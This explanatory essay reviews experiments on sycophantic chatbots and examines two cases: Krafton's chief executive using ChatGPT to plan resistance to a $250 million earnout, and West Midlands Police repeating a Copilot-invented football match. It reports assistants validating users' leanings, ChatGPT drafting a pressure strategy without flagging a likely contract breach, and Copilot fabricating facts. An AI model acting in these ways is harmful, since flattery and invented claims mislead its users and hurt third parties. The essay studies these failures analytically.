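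The third experiment tested what makes a sycophantic chatbot persuasive. Its 1,183 participants talked to a version of GPT-5, Claude or Gemini that either validated or questioned them, and that either cited facts or did not. The validating chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than the questioning ones did, but only when the chatbots cited facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the 2-4-6 experiment, where the choice of examples mattered more than praise.

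### Thirty decisions with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people decide differently after talking to a chatbot than they would on their own. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30. To avoid picking tasks that would favour one result, they took the whole set, apart from one special case, from an earlier economics study. The tasks included working out a tax bill, dividing savings between a bank account and a stock fund, and deciding how much money to share with a stranger. Seven of the tasks had a correct answer.

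For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". Then they either decided alone, talked to a default chatbot, or talked to a more sycophantic version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Every participant did some tasks in each way. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes. They opened with a prepared message that described the problem and stated the participant's leaning, and about 86% of participants sent it unedited.

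The default chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given point if that point favoured the user. The researchers then measured its effect on decisions with a simple difference:

gap = average choice of people leaning towards more − average choice of people leaning towards less

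The default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, from 1.03 without AI. Standard deviations put choices in different tasks on a common scale. Each group moved roughly half of that 0.22. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was distinguishable from chance in only ten, even at a lenient threshold. The gap would have grown if the chatbot had pushed everyone further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that the gap would grow.

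With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03, indistinguishable from no change. So sycophancy does tend to harm decisions, as people fear, but in these tasks the default chatbot also gave users enough information to outweigh that harm. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts and, for tasks with a correct answer, where it mentioned a number close to that answer. The time people spent chatting made no difference. The balance of supporting and opposing arguments predicted the effect better than flattery did, which agrees with what Rathje and colleagues found about facts and validation. These are correlations within the experiment, and the researchers present them as suggestive.

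The figure of 0.22 also depends partly on three tasks that offered only two options. When the researchers measured participants' certainty about those choices instead of the choices themselves, the narrowing fell to about 0.13. A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, because two groups can converge on a poor decision. For a task like sharing money with a stranger, it is hard to say what an improvement would be. The direct evidence that the chatbot helped comes from the seven tasks with a correct answer, where it reduced errors by a modest 0.12 standard deviations.

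### Why the results differ

The alternative to the agreeable chatbot varied from one experiment to the next, and so did how agreeable it was.

| Experiment | Agreeable chatbot | Alternative | Effect of the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | Affirming, at about the rate of commercial models | Disapproving chatbot | People surer they were right, less willing to repair |
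| Ibrahim and colleagues | Had a prompt to agree | Neutral chatbot | No extra certainty or blame |
| Rathje and colleagues | Default | Chat about pets | No significant increase in extremity |
| Rathje and colleagues | Had a prompt to validate | Chat about pets | Attitudes slightly more extreme and certain |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | No chatbot | Choices closer together, smaller errors |
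| Conlon and Schwardmann | Had a prompt to be more sycophantic | No chatbot | Choices about the same, more certainty |

Two experiments compared a default chatbot with no advice on the subject, and neither found that the chatbot made people more extreme on average. The clearest harm appears in comparisons with a chatbot that objected. An agreeable assistant can be better than no adviser and still worse than a critical one. The results of Conlon and Schwardmann are therefore most relevant to a company deciding whether to let its staff consult an assistant at all, while those of Cheng and colleagues are more useful to a company choosing how to set one up.

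None of these experiments compared the chatbot's effect with a real human adviser's. Cheng and colleagues compared how often people and models endorse a user's actions, but the participants who believed their advice came from a person were reading AI-written text. Colleagues also flatter each other, and a worker who did not ask the assistant might have asked a friend at work instead.

The evidence suggests that agreeable advice can be harmful even when a question has a correct answer, although facts might be expected to limit how far the assistant can go along with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks with a correct answer and tasks without one. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices used an assistant to find faults in machine-learning programs, a task whose results anyone can check. A highly sycophantic version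 reinforced their misconceptions and led to poor performance, and most of them did not notice its sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths's puzzle also had a correct answer, which nearly everyone who used the default chatbot missed.

It may matter more whether the assistant can supply information that the user lacks. An assistant can work out a tax bill or explain how a stock fund behaves, so the user may learn something even from a slanted reply. In a quarrel, the assistant has only one party's account, and if it agrees with that party it adds little except encouragement. This is an inference from comparing the experiments, and no team tested it directly. If it is right, the analyst who asked about her supplier was in a position more like that of the person in the quarrel, because the assistant did not have the supplier's accounts either.

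Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could also do more harm where people's identity is at stake. In their tasks with a moral side, the gap narrowed by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 in the other tasks, but the 0.07 was not distinguishable from either zero or 0.16. A manager defending her own plan has more at stake than someone dividing a few dollars, so the average across the 30 tasks may make sycophancy look less harmful than it would be for her.

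### Earned and unearned confidence

Talking to the default chatbot made people more certain of their decisions. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations while errors fell by 0.12, so at least part of the extra confidence was justified. The two figures are on different scales, so their similarity does not mean that the rise in confidence matched the rise in accuracy. To find out whether all the extra confidence was justified, researchers would have to check whether people who said they were 80% certain were right about 80% of the time.

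The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty on those tasks by 0.17 but reduced errors by only 0.04, a change too small to distinguish from zero. However, the evidence that it was less helpful than the default chatbot is weak, because the difference in accuracy between the two could easily be due to chance. The results are clearer for the other 23 tasks, which had no answer key. Certainty on those rose by 0.12 with the default chatbot and by 0.19 with the more sycophantic one.

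The more sycophantic version also made people more confident that their initial leaning was right, even though their choices stayed about the same. A company that looked only at decisions would have missed this effect.

People's confidence in their views can rise even when an assistant has not been told to agree with them. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss stronger content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Across all four versions, confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions' averages. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the default,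 but the overall difference among the four versions in how often it fell was just short of significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The study had no group without a chatbot, so part of the average rise may come from answering the same question twice.

### Accuracy and approval in less agreeable models

Naveed and Fain also tested whether each version of the model would keep a correct answer when a user disagreed. On a set of ordinary knowledge questions, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions had not changed the model's general knowledge. The researchers then gave each version a different set of questions and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the default with 60%, the mildly sycophantic version with 45% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%.

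A few sentences of instructions therefore made a large difference under pressure. But because the simulated user was on the wrong side, a model that never changed its mind would do well on this test, even though it would also reject valid corrections. The researchers told the objective version to reconsider when a user offered new evidence, but this test does not show how well it did so.

People liked the objective version least, though they still rated it fairly well. After the policy discussions, they gave it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic version. It scored 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.3 for the default version, and was the least satisfying to use. The participants rated it after discussing opinions, not after watching it answer factual questions, so the results do not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers.

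Other experiments found a similar preference for agreement. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and were about 13% more willing to return to the same source. Many called the affirming chatbot "objective" or "fair". In the political experiments, people saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

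But approval seems to rise with agreement up to roughly the level of current assistants and then to level off. In Naveed and Fain's study, neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

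This helps to explain why the researchers draw opposite conclusions about the market. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that competition is not making sycophancy worse. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there was no upward trend in sycophancy after 2024, and about three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's default chatbot. Cheng and colleagues argue that competition will not solve the problem, because users reward affirmation. If users' approval levels off near the present default level of sycophancy, both arguments are right, and companies have little commercial reason to make their models more or less sycophantic. Companies can still misjudge what users will approve of, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

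A company might accept lower ratings from its staff if a less agreeable assistant improved their work. Naveed and Fain looked for such an improvement in a second study, in which 198 people drafted two emails, asked one of the four versions for feedback and revised their drafts. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default, but their final emails were no better. An AI grader that did not know which version had given the feedback found that the drafts improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale whichever version people used. A complaint about headphones may be too easy a task to show a difference, and the study did not test whether people catch a serious mistake.

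It is also unclear whether people disliked the objective version because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed, since the instructions changed both at once. If manner were the cause, a more tactful assistant could be as accurate without losing people's approval. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone gives this idea only limited support. A warmer style did not improve people's ratings of the reply's quality or their willingness to return, and affirming replies still scored higher than disapproving ones.

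## Krafton's chief executive and the Subnautica 2 payout

In June 2025 Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean game publisher Krafton, used ChatGPT to look for a way to avoid paying up to $250 million. Krafton had promised the money to the former owners and staff of Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game Subnautica, if sales were good enough. A month later Krafton fired the studio's three leaders, and the former owners sued. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) ruled in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* on 16 March 2026 that Krafton had broken its contract.

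The lawsuit had no control group, so it cannot show what Kim would have done without a chatbot. But the trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, produced more than 1,500 exhibits, including internal messages in which Kim and his colleagues discussed what to do, sometimes on the same day that he consulted ChatGPT.

### The contract and the forecast

Krafton bought Unknown Worlds in October 2021 for $500 million plus an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the business performs after the sale. The contract set the amount by a formula:

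earnout = $3.12 × (revenue − $69.8 million), up to $250 million

The payout was based on the studio's revenue in its best four consecutive quarters before the end of 2025, a deadline that the sellers could extend by six months. The payout would reach its cap at about $150 million of revenue. Between the threshold and the cap, Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue, but it would owe nothing on revenue after the deadline, so it stood to gain from delaying a successful game.

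The sellers had protected themselves against this. The founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the chief executive, Ted Gill, kept control of the studio's operations, including when to launch games, for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, which the contract limited to fraud or intentional dishonesty, felonies, gross misconduct and wrongful disclosure of secrets.

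By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release Subnautica 2 that August in early access, where players buy an unfinished game and help improve it. Krafton's finance team forecast that a successful release would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. In its own analysis, Krafton valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. Kim had led the acquisition and thought Krafton had overpaid. On 20 May he told Cleveland that the payment could significantly reduce the studio's book value, that he would have to answer for this, and that he wondered whether they needed to rush the release. He also feared being seen as a "pushover".

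A week later, some Krafton executives told the studio that the game was not ready. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, wrote to a colleague that he was starting to think people were making excuses not to pay.

### From "whether" to "how"

On 2 June, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim about the dismissals he was already considering. She thought it "highly likely" that Krafton would still owe the earnout if the studio met its sales target, even after a dismissal for cause. She wrote that Krafton would gain little except the satisfaction of punishing the three, and would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

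Kim then asked ChatGPT, which gave him a similar answer. "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out," he wrote to Park, adding that under such a contract Krafton could "only be dragged around". The words "now" and "starts" may mean that earlier replies had been more favorable to Krafton, but one message is weak evidence of this, and the conversation no longer exists.

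On this evidence, ChatGPT was not sycophantic about whether Krafton could avoid the payment. Its answer was unwelcome to Kim and matched a well-placed colleague's view. The earlier calculation about endorsements suggested that an objection from an agreeable assistant deserves more weight than its approval. Kim seems to have believed the answer, but he then asked for something else.

According to Will, Kim followed ChatGPT's suggestion to set up a task force called Project X, which was to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. Around 5 June, he asked ChatGPT how to proceed if there was no deal. It wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of the strategy's recommendations over the next month, and she linked three of the five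 main ones to specific acts.

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Get its framing in first, by repeating that quality and fans' trust are the priority | Posted a message to fans on 12 June, saying that it had asked Cleveland and McGuire to lead the game again and, falsely, that they were considering it |
| Lock down publishing rights on Steam and consoles, and access to the code | Locked the studio out of Steam, the largest PC shop for its games, so that it could not release Subnautica 2 |
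| Prepare legal materials, log all communications and seek outside advice | Sent the founders a letter of legal demands on 10 June and gathered evidence of Cleveland's film work |
| Offer key staff retention packages and line up replacements | Will describes no matching act |
| Combine legal and financial pressure with support and incentives | Will draws no explicit match, but Krafton discussed a buyout while the studio was locked out of Steam |

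The buyout talks stalled. On 27 June Yoon told Kim that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton dismissed all three leaders on 1 July.

Asking how to proceed without a deal assumes that Krafton will keep resisting the payment. An assistant can answer without calling resistance wise or lawful and still give the user a plan for it. Such an answer also validates the decision to resist, though it contains no praise and perhaps no false statement. Many tests of sycophancy check whether a model accepts a wrong claim or approves of an action. ChatGPT's answer about cancelling the earnout would have passed such a test, and the test might not have flagged its strategy for proceeding without a deal.

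The strategy was also hard to reconcile with the contract, which gave the studio's leaders control over launches. Locking them out of Steam took that control away, and a careful adviser would have flagged this as a probable breach. The summary Will quotes recommends the step without a warning, though she quotes only part of the document and a warning may appear elsewhere in it.

### What ChatGPT added

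Kim already had his motive and was thinking about dismissing the studio's leaders before he consulted ChatGPT. The quoted summary suggests preparing for resignations and departures but does not recommend dismissing anyone.

Krafton's staff had also begun to plan. On 4 June, after talking to Kim, Yoon circulated next steps that included telling Gill that Krafton was still in "internal alignment". He attached a draft announcement telling fans that the game would be delayed and that the founders had not been involved in it. The draft appears to predate the no-deal strategy, so ChatGPT probably did not originate the idea of appealing to fans, although Kim later suggested having it write the message. Krafton also did not need ChatGPT's advice to talk about quality, since its executives had called the game unready in May.

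The match between the strategy and Krafton's conduct is therefore weaker evidence of the AI's influence than it looks in the table. Companies in a dispute commonly prepare legal papers, seek public support and secure the assets they are fighting over, even when nobody has consulted an AI. The confirming triples in the 2-4-6 experiment were weak evidence for the same reason, since they fitted a guess whether or not it was right. The Steam lockout is better evidence because it is more specific and the opinion describes no earlier proposal for it. Even so, an owner who wants to stop a game's release could easily think of a Steam lockout without an AI.

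Will did not have to settle this, because the case was about whether Krafton broke the contract, not where it got its ideas. ChatGPT most likely made the campaign quicker and better organised, and the idea of the lockout may have come from it. There is little sign that it gave Kim a new goal. Nobody measured his confidence, so we cannot tell from the case whether the strategy made him surer that he would succeed.

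Kim had brought in Krafton's legal department by the end of May. Fortune (2026) nevertheless wrote that he "didn't call his lawyers" and opened ChatGPT instead, which would make the chatbot a substitute for human advice. According to PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2*, Kim testified that he had talked to the legal, finance and public relations teams, and had used ChatGPT for faster answers, "just like Google search". That comparison fits his question about cancelling the earnout, but not the no-deal strategy, which was a plan ChatGPT wrote for his dispute.

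### What became of the objections

Several people at Krafton had doubts. The day before her warning about dismissals, Park had told Kim that the current version of the game was not in such bad shape, which would make its readiness debatable in court. Krafton's creative director preferred to go ahead with early access in 2025, as the developers wanted. Some colleagues may also have worried about how much Kim relied on the chatbot. GamesRadar+'s *Krafton CEO confirms he "actually searched on ChatGPT" for "faster answers"* reports that a lawyer at the trial quoted Krafton executives as saying that Kim should return to Korea and "start working with humans". The remark comes from the other side's cross-examination, so it may lack context.

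ChatGPT's answer had supported Park's view, and it did not argue Kim out of it. Her objection dropped out of consideration when Kim set up Project X, a task force that could pursue a deal or a takeover but whose mandate did not include letting the studio release its game and paying whatever the contract required. From then on, Krafton's staff were also working on how to bring about a deal or a takeover. The legal department drafted the letter to the founders, and Yoon worked on the announcement and later proposed the takeover. Park was already on the studio's board and remained on it when Krafton replaced the three leaders with its own representatives on 1 July. That day, the new board resolved that the game could not go into early access without a majority vote of its members. The opinion does not record how Park voted or any further warning from her, though she may have given one.

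Like a chatbot, people can evidently shift from considering whether to do something to working out how, especially when their chief executive asks. One difference is that Park had given a reason for her objection and could have raised it again when she saw the next step. ChatGPT had no responsibility for the outcome, and Kim could start a new conversation whenever he liked. Krafton could have dealt with both problems by going back to Park or the lawyers to ask whether the contract allowed each item in the strategy.

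### The deleted conversations

Before the trial, the sellers complained that Krafton had refused to produce Kim's ChatGPT conversations and then confirmed that they no longer existed. Krafton disputed this account in a statement to Kotaku and called it a distraction. It accused Cleveland of reminding the other two leaders to delete anything "incriminating" from their own ChatGPT accounts. Will does not address that accusation in the opinion.

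Kim admitted at the trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. PC Gamer reports that the deleted conversations included the one he mentioned to Park on 2 June and the one about a no-deal scenario, while others from around the same time survived. He said he had learned OpenAI could use company information for training, and had deleted the chats that contained confidential material. The selective deletion fits this explanation, but also fits an attempt to remove the most damaging chats. Concern about OpenAI's use of the data does not explain why he kept no copy on Krafton's own systems. The no-deal strategy had included a recommendation to log all communications.

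The court could still establish part of what happened because Kim had shared it with colleagues. His message to Park preserved the substance of one answer, and Yoon had received the strategy. But Kim's prompts are missing, so nobody can tell whether he gave ChatGPT the contract or mentioned Park's warning, or how he worded the questions that led to Project X and the strategy. Since wording can strongly affect a model's answers, it is also impossible to tell how far the aggressive steps came from Kim's requests rather than from ChatGPT.

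Will noted the deletion in a footnote and imposed no penalty for it in the March ruling. In *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, the Mayer Brown lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger thought the deletion might matter more when the court decided damages. They also warned that conversations with chatbots may not be legally privileged. They read the ruling as relying on the ChatGPT exchanges to show that Krafton's stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. That is right, but Kim's messages to Park and Yoon also suggested a pretext, and Krafton would probably have lost without the chatbot evidence.

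### Krafton's defence and the ruling

In the dismissal letters, Krafton's only stated reason was that the three leaders intended to release Subnautica 2 prematurely, which would damage the game's reputation. During the lawsuit, Krafton stopped relying on that reason and argued instead that Cleveland and McGuire had secretly gone into semi-retirement while Gill covered for them, and that all three had copied large amounts of company data before they were dismissed.

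Both arguments had some basis. After an earlier game failed, Cleveland was spending about four hours a week on the studio's business, mostly on a possible Subnautica film, and McGuire had moved to research on the social effects of games. Kim testified that he had expected both men to keep their original jobs until the earnout period ended. McGuire had also downloaded 99,902 files, and Cleveland had downloaded 72,140.

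But the contract did not require the founders to stay in those jobs. Only intentional dishonesty, which Will interpreted as a deliberate aim to deceive, could justify the dismissals on the grounds Krafton argued. The founders had not hidden their new roles. Krafton had approved their new titles, processed their pay cuts from nearly $400,000 to $100,000, and encouraged Cleveland's film work. Will called the mass downloads wrong but found that the three had made them to protect the studio's work during a takeover attempt, kept the files confidential and returned them.

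Krafton had therefore broken the contract twice, by dismissing the leaders without cause and by taking control of the studio. Will reinstated Gill with authority over the launch and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. Cleveland and McGuire did not get their posts back, because the contract let the sellers keep control as long as one of the three was employed. The court also extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence, to 15 September 2026, and left damages for a second phase.

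### The release and the settlement

The two sides kept fighting over the early-access launch (Parreno, *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*, 2026). The game came out in May 2026 and had sold more than 4 million copies by the start of July, enough to trigger the payout (Engadget, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*, 2026). In the 2025 forecast, 1.67 million copies would have been enough. The sales do not show that the delay was harmless to the sellers, or that the game was ready in August 2025. Nine more months of work may have improved it, as Krafton's original argument implied, but Krafton dropped that argument, so the court never had to rule on it.

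On 1 July 2026, a year after the dismissals, Krafton and the three former leaders announced a settlement. Gill left again, this time by agreement. He told Bloomberg that the development team would receive "significantly more" than under the original deal, and that the bonuses would go to all the studio's staff in three annual instalments. PC Gamer's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO immediately peaces out* put the possible cost at about a third of Krafton's profit for 2025. The parties agreed to dismiss all pending proceedings, which ended the damages phase and any appeal before the court had decided how much harm Krafton's campaign had done to the sellers or whether Kim's deletions should count against the company.

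## West Midlands Police and the ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

In October 2025 officials in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. They acted on the advice of West Midlands Police, whose officers described the fans as an unusual danger to the public. Eight days later the force defended that advice in a written report, which mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that never took place and had been made up by Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

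Krafton's chief executive consulted ChatGPT himself and knew which answers came from it. At West Midlands Police, someone used Copilot without authorisation, and several people passed on its output. The chief constable then answered Parliament's questions about that output without knowing it came from Copilot.

Two inquiries reconstructed most of what happened. Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate for England and Wales, sent preliminary findings to the Home Secretary on 14 January 2026. His letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), a report by members of Parliament, followed on 22 February and used some confidential evidence not mentioned in Cooke's letter.

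### Who made the decision

British police plan large events with three levels of command. A gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders run particular tasks such as intelligence. For this match, officers took the force's advice to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, where the council, the police and other bodies discuss safety at sports grounds. The group advises on the safety certificate that the council issues. On 16 October the group's chair wrote to Aston Villa, advising the club to give Maccabi's fans no tickets.

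So many bodies were involved that each could say another was responsible. Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, told the committee that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police" and that the advisory group was accountable for it. The leader of Birmingham City Council called the police the "key drivers" of the ban in the council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026). The government later pointed out that advisory groups do not make binding decisions. The committee concluded that the council was ultimately responsible and that the police had the most influence.

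### The call with the Dutch police

The force had real grounds for concern. In early September it received what it rated as high-confidence intelligence of calls among some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. Fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw had also caused serious disorder in 2023. Even so, the police at first planned to host the Maccabi supporters and considered ways to keep them apart from everyone else.

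They changed their minds after an online meeting on 1 October with Dutch police commanders, who had dealt with violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Dutch official accounts describe some initial disorder by Maccabi fans, followed by a violent and antisemitic response from some locals. A peer review by the UK Football Policing Unit called the information from this meeting the "tipping point".

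Nobody recorded the meeting or took minutes. The chief inspector who attended told the Home Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that he had made notes and put them into an email he sent on 9 October. He then threw the notes away. Cooke compared the surviving documents with the participants' accounts and could not establish exactly what the Dutch officers had said. The officers agree that they told the chief inspector they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. But they told the committee that they were referring to the confrontation between fans and locals, not only to the fans' behaviour.

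At the advisory group's first meeting, on 7 October, the police already preferred to have no away fans. According to minutes that one MP read out, they based this preference on conversations with peers and professional judgement, "in the absence of intelligence". The minutes seem incomplete, since the chief inspector said officers had passed on the Dutch information orally. Cooke reviewed the recording and found no material inaccuracy in the silver commander's briefing.

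### Reasons written on request

On 9 October the chair of the advisory group asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander replied the next day with a letter that included several inaccurate statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October other officers briefed the group orally without repeating those errors, and the group advised the ban.

The Prime Minister publicly called the decision wrong the same day. Amid the criticism, the gold commander asked for another meeting, and the chair asked for a written report of the evidence. The report had to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", because the group would use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander wrote it, and the group discussed it on 24 October. It contained much more material than the oral briefings and was much less accurate. Cooke listed eight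 of its errors.

| Claim in the report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | No evidence for this; Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had conflated several sources and stated the result as fact |
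| 500 to 600 fans apparently set out to target Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report refers to an assault on one driver |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group |
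| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The group's reconsideration was unlikely to be independent, because the force that had recommended the ban also supplied the evidence for reviewing it. By then, backing down would have been publicly embarrassing. In the committee's view, the group's requests for justification gave the police the chance to "further harden their evidence, to the extent that false claims were made". As with the analyst's five reasons for trusting her supplier, adding more reasons did not make the conclusion better supported.

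### What came from Copilot

Cooke traced only the West Ham match to AI. The chief constable had told inspectors that the force used no AI tools for the report, but another interviewee said the error came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

The Home Affairs Committee later found that Copilot had contributed more than this. Confidential evidence indicated that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. Some of the questionable information in the gold commander's letter of 10 October also came from an AI search. The committee does not list these claims, but it says that senior officers repeated them at its hearing on 1 December. It cites the exchange in which MPs challenged the claims about 500 to 600 fans, links to the military and people in the river, so at least one of those three probably came from Copilot.

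The figure of 5,000 officers came from people rather than AI, although accounts of its origin differ. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs that it was the silver commander's professional assumption about a deployment of several days. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned the figure when discussing a different match, in Paris. No published evidence links AI to the claims about flags, taxi drivers or injured officers, and the official Dutch reports that the force had reviewed gave more modest versions of them. Most of the eight errors were therefore probably human exaggerations, but nobody has published a source for every claim.

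The invented match reached the advisory group on 24 October, so it cannot have persuaded the group to advise a ban on 16 October. The AI material in the letter of 10 October could have had some effect, because the chair received it before the group decided. Cooke also assumed that the commanders had the letter's inaccuracies in mind when they made their final recommendation. But the police had already stated their preference for a ban on 7 October, and the letter was a reply to someone who wanted better reasons for it. On this evidence, Copilot strengthened the case for the ban but probably did not give the police the idea.

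The dates of the Copilot queries, which are not public, could change this assessment. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who became gold commander on 17 October, told MPs that officers had presented the open-source research at the first gold meeting, when the force still expected to host the fans. The earliest gold meeting that Cooke reviewed took place on 17 September. If O'Hara is right, the West Ham match was an error already in the force's files when the silver commander used it, and nobody had looked for it to justify a ban. In the same answer, O'Hara said that "AI was not used", so his account needs support from documents.

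The West Ham claim was also a weak argument for a ban. The sentence Cooke quotes gives an opponent, a competition and a date, but includes no allegation of trouble. According to Guildford, an officer had first searched the national football intelligence system for Maccabi's previous visits and found nothing. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, explained that Maccabi had played in Britain before but the system held no record of any incidents. That empty result was mild evidence in the fans' favour. The force did not report it, but kept searching and ended up with a match that had never taken place.

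It is impossible to tell whether Copilot was sycophantic without seeing the prompts. If the officer asked only when Maccabi had last played in Britain, Copilot hallucinated without endorsing anybody's opinion. In that case, its answer became support for the ban only when the silver commander put it in the report. If the officer asked for evidence that the fans were dangerous, Copilot may have done what the assistant did for the analyst. The queries about Amsterdam matter more to this question than the one about West Ham because they were about the fans' behaviour.

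### Confirmation bias and the missing checks

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias about the Maccabi fans influenced both the force's recommendation and how strongly officers presented it. The committee agreed. One piece of evidence is that the police spoke to the Dutch police but apparently not to forces elsewhere in Europe that had dealt with Maccabi's fans more recently.

All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or the fans look more to blame, and the claim about the river blamed the victim's fellow supporters. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven counting against the fans would have been 1 in 128. The true odds are less extreme, because Cooke chose which errors to list and several may share a source. Even so, carelessness alone would probably have produced a few mistakes in the fans' favour.

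The police also heard too little from people who might have disagreed. They consulted the Community Security Trust, a charity that protects British Jews. Its representative warned them that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community, and said he did not speak for Jews in Birmingham. The force did not consult local Jewish representatives until it had recommended the ban, yet officers told the advisory group on 7 October that Jewish community groups were among those with concerns about the match.

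The force had a system for catching errors. O'Hara told MPs that intelligence staff assess each item, look for corroboration and give it a handling code before commanders rely on it. But some of the material in the report of 24 October never went through the force's intelligence structure, and the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing it. Anyone who checked West Ham's fixtures would have found the error within minutes. The committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on the information it received, including the false information from AI.

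The advisory group, which reviewed the claims from outside the force, did little better. Cooke was fairly lenient towards it, because the police had sent an unusual number of senior officers to its meetings and argued so strongly that its members had "little or no option" but to agree. The committee was harsher, pointing out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record and that the group could have examined the claims critically.

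Roberts, whose unit carried out the peer review, had received a report on Maccabi's fans from Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism. He did not feed it into the risk assessment, partly because he thought the force's direct conversation with the Dutch police had superseded Lord Mann's account of Amsterdam. Foster told MPs that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session, he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the intelligence.

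Both men were therefore relying on the force's version of a conversation that nobody had recorded, so their agreement with the police added little independent support. Their errors were correlated even without AI, because they shared a human source.

### Antisemitism and political pressure

Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the force's recommendation, and the committee received no evidence suggesting it was a motive. But both criticised the failure to consult local Jews. The committee said this failure had given some people a basis for seeing the ban as antisemitic.

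Cooke and the committee agreed less about political influence. Cooke saw nothing to suggest that political interference had influenced individual officers, but he deferred the question of politicians sitting on the advisory group to his final report, while the committee examined it. Councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the group, and one of them called some Maccabi fans "thugs" at the first meeting without having declared an interest. She withdrew from the 24 October meeting. The committee could not conclude that political pressure had caused the ban, but it also could not say with any confidence that the decision was free of political influence.

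Pressure from ministers may have made the police's evidence worse. Ministers wanted the fans to attend but did not say so publicly until after the group had given its advice. The police then had to defend a decision they had already announced, and they produced their least accurate document while doing so. The committee thought that a private intervention a week earlier, with an offer of extra resources, might have changed the outcome.

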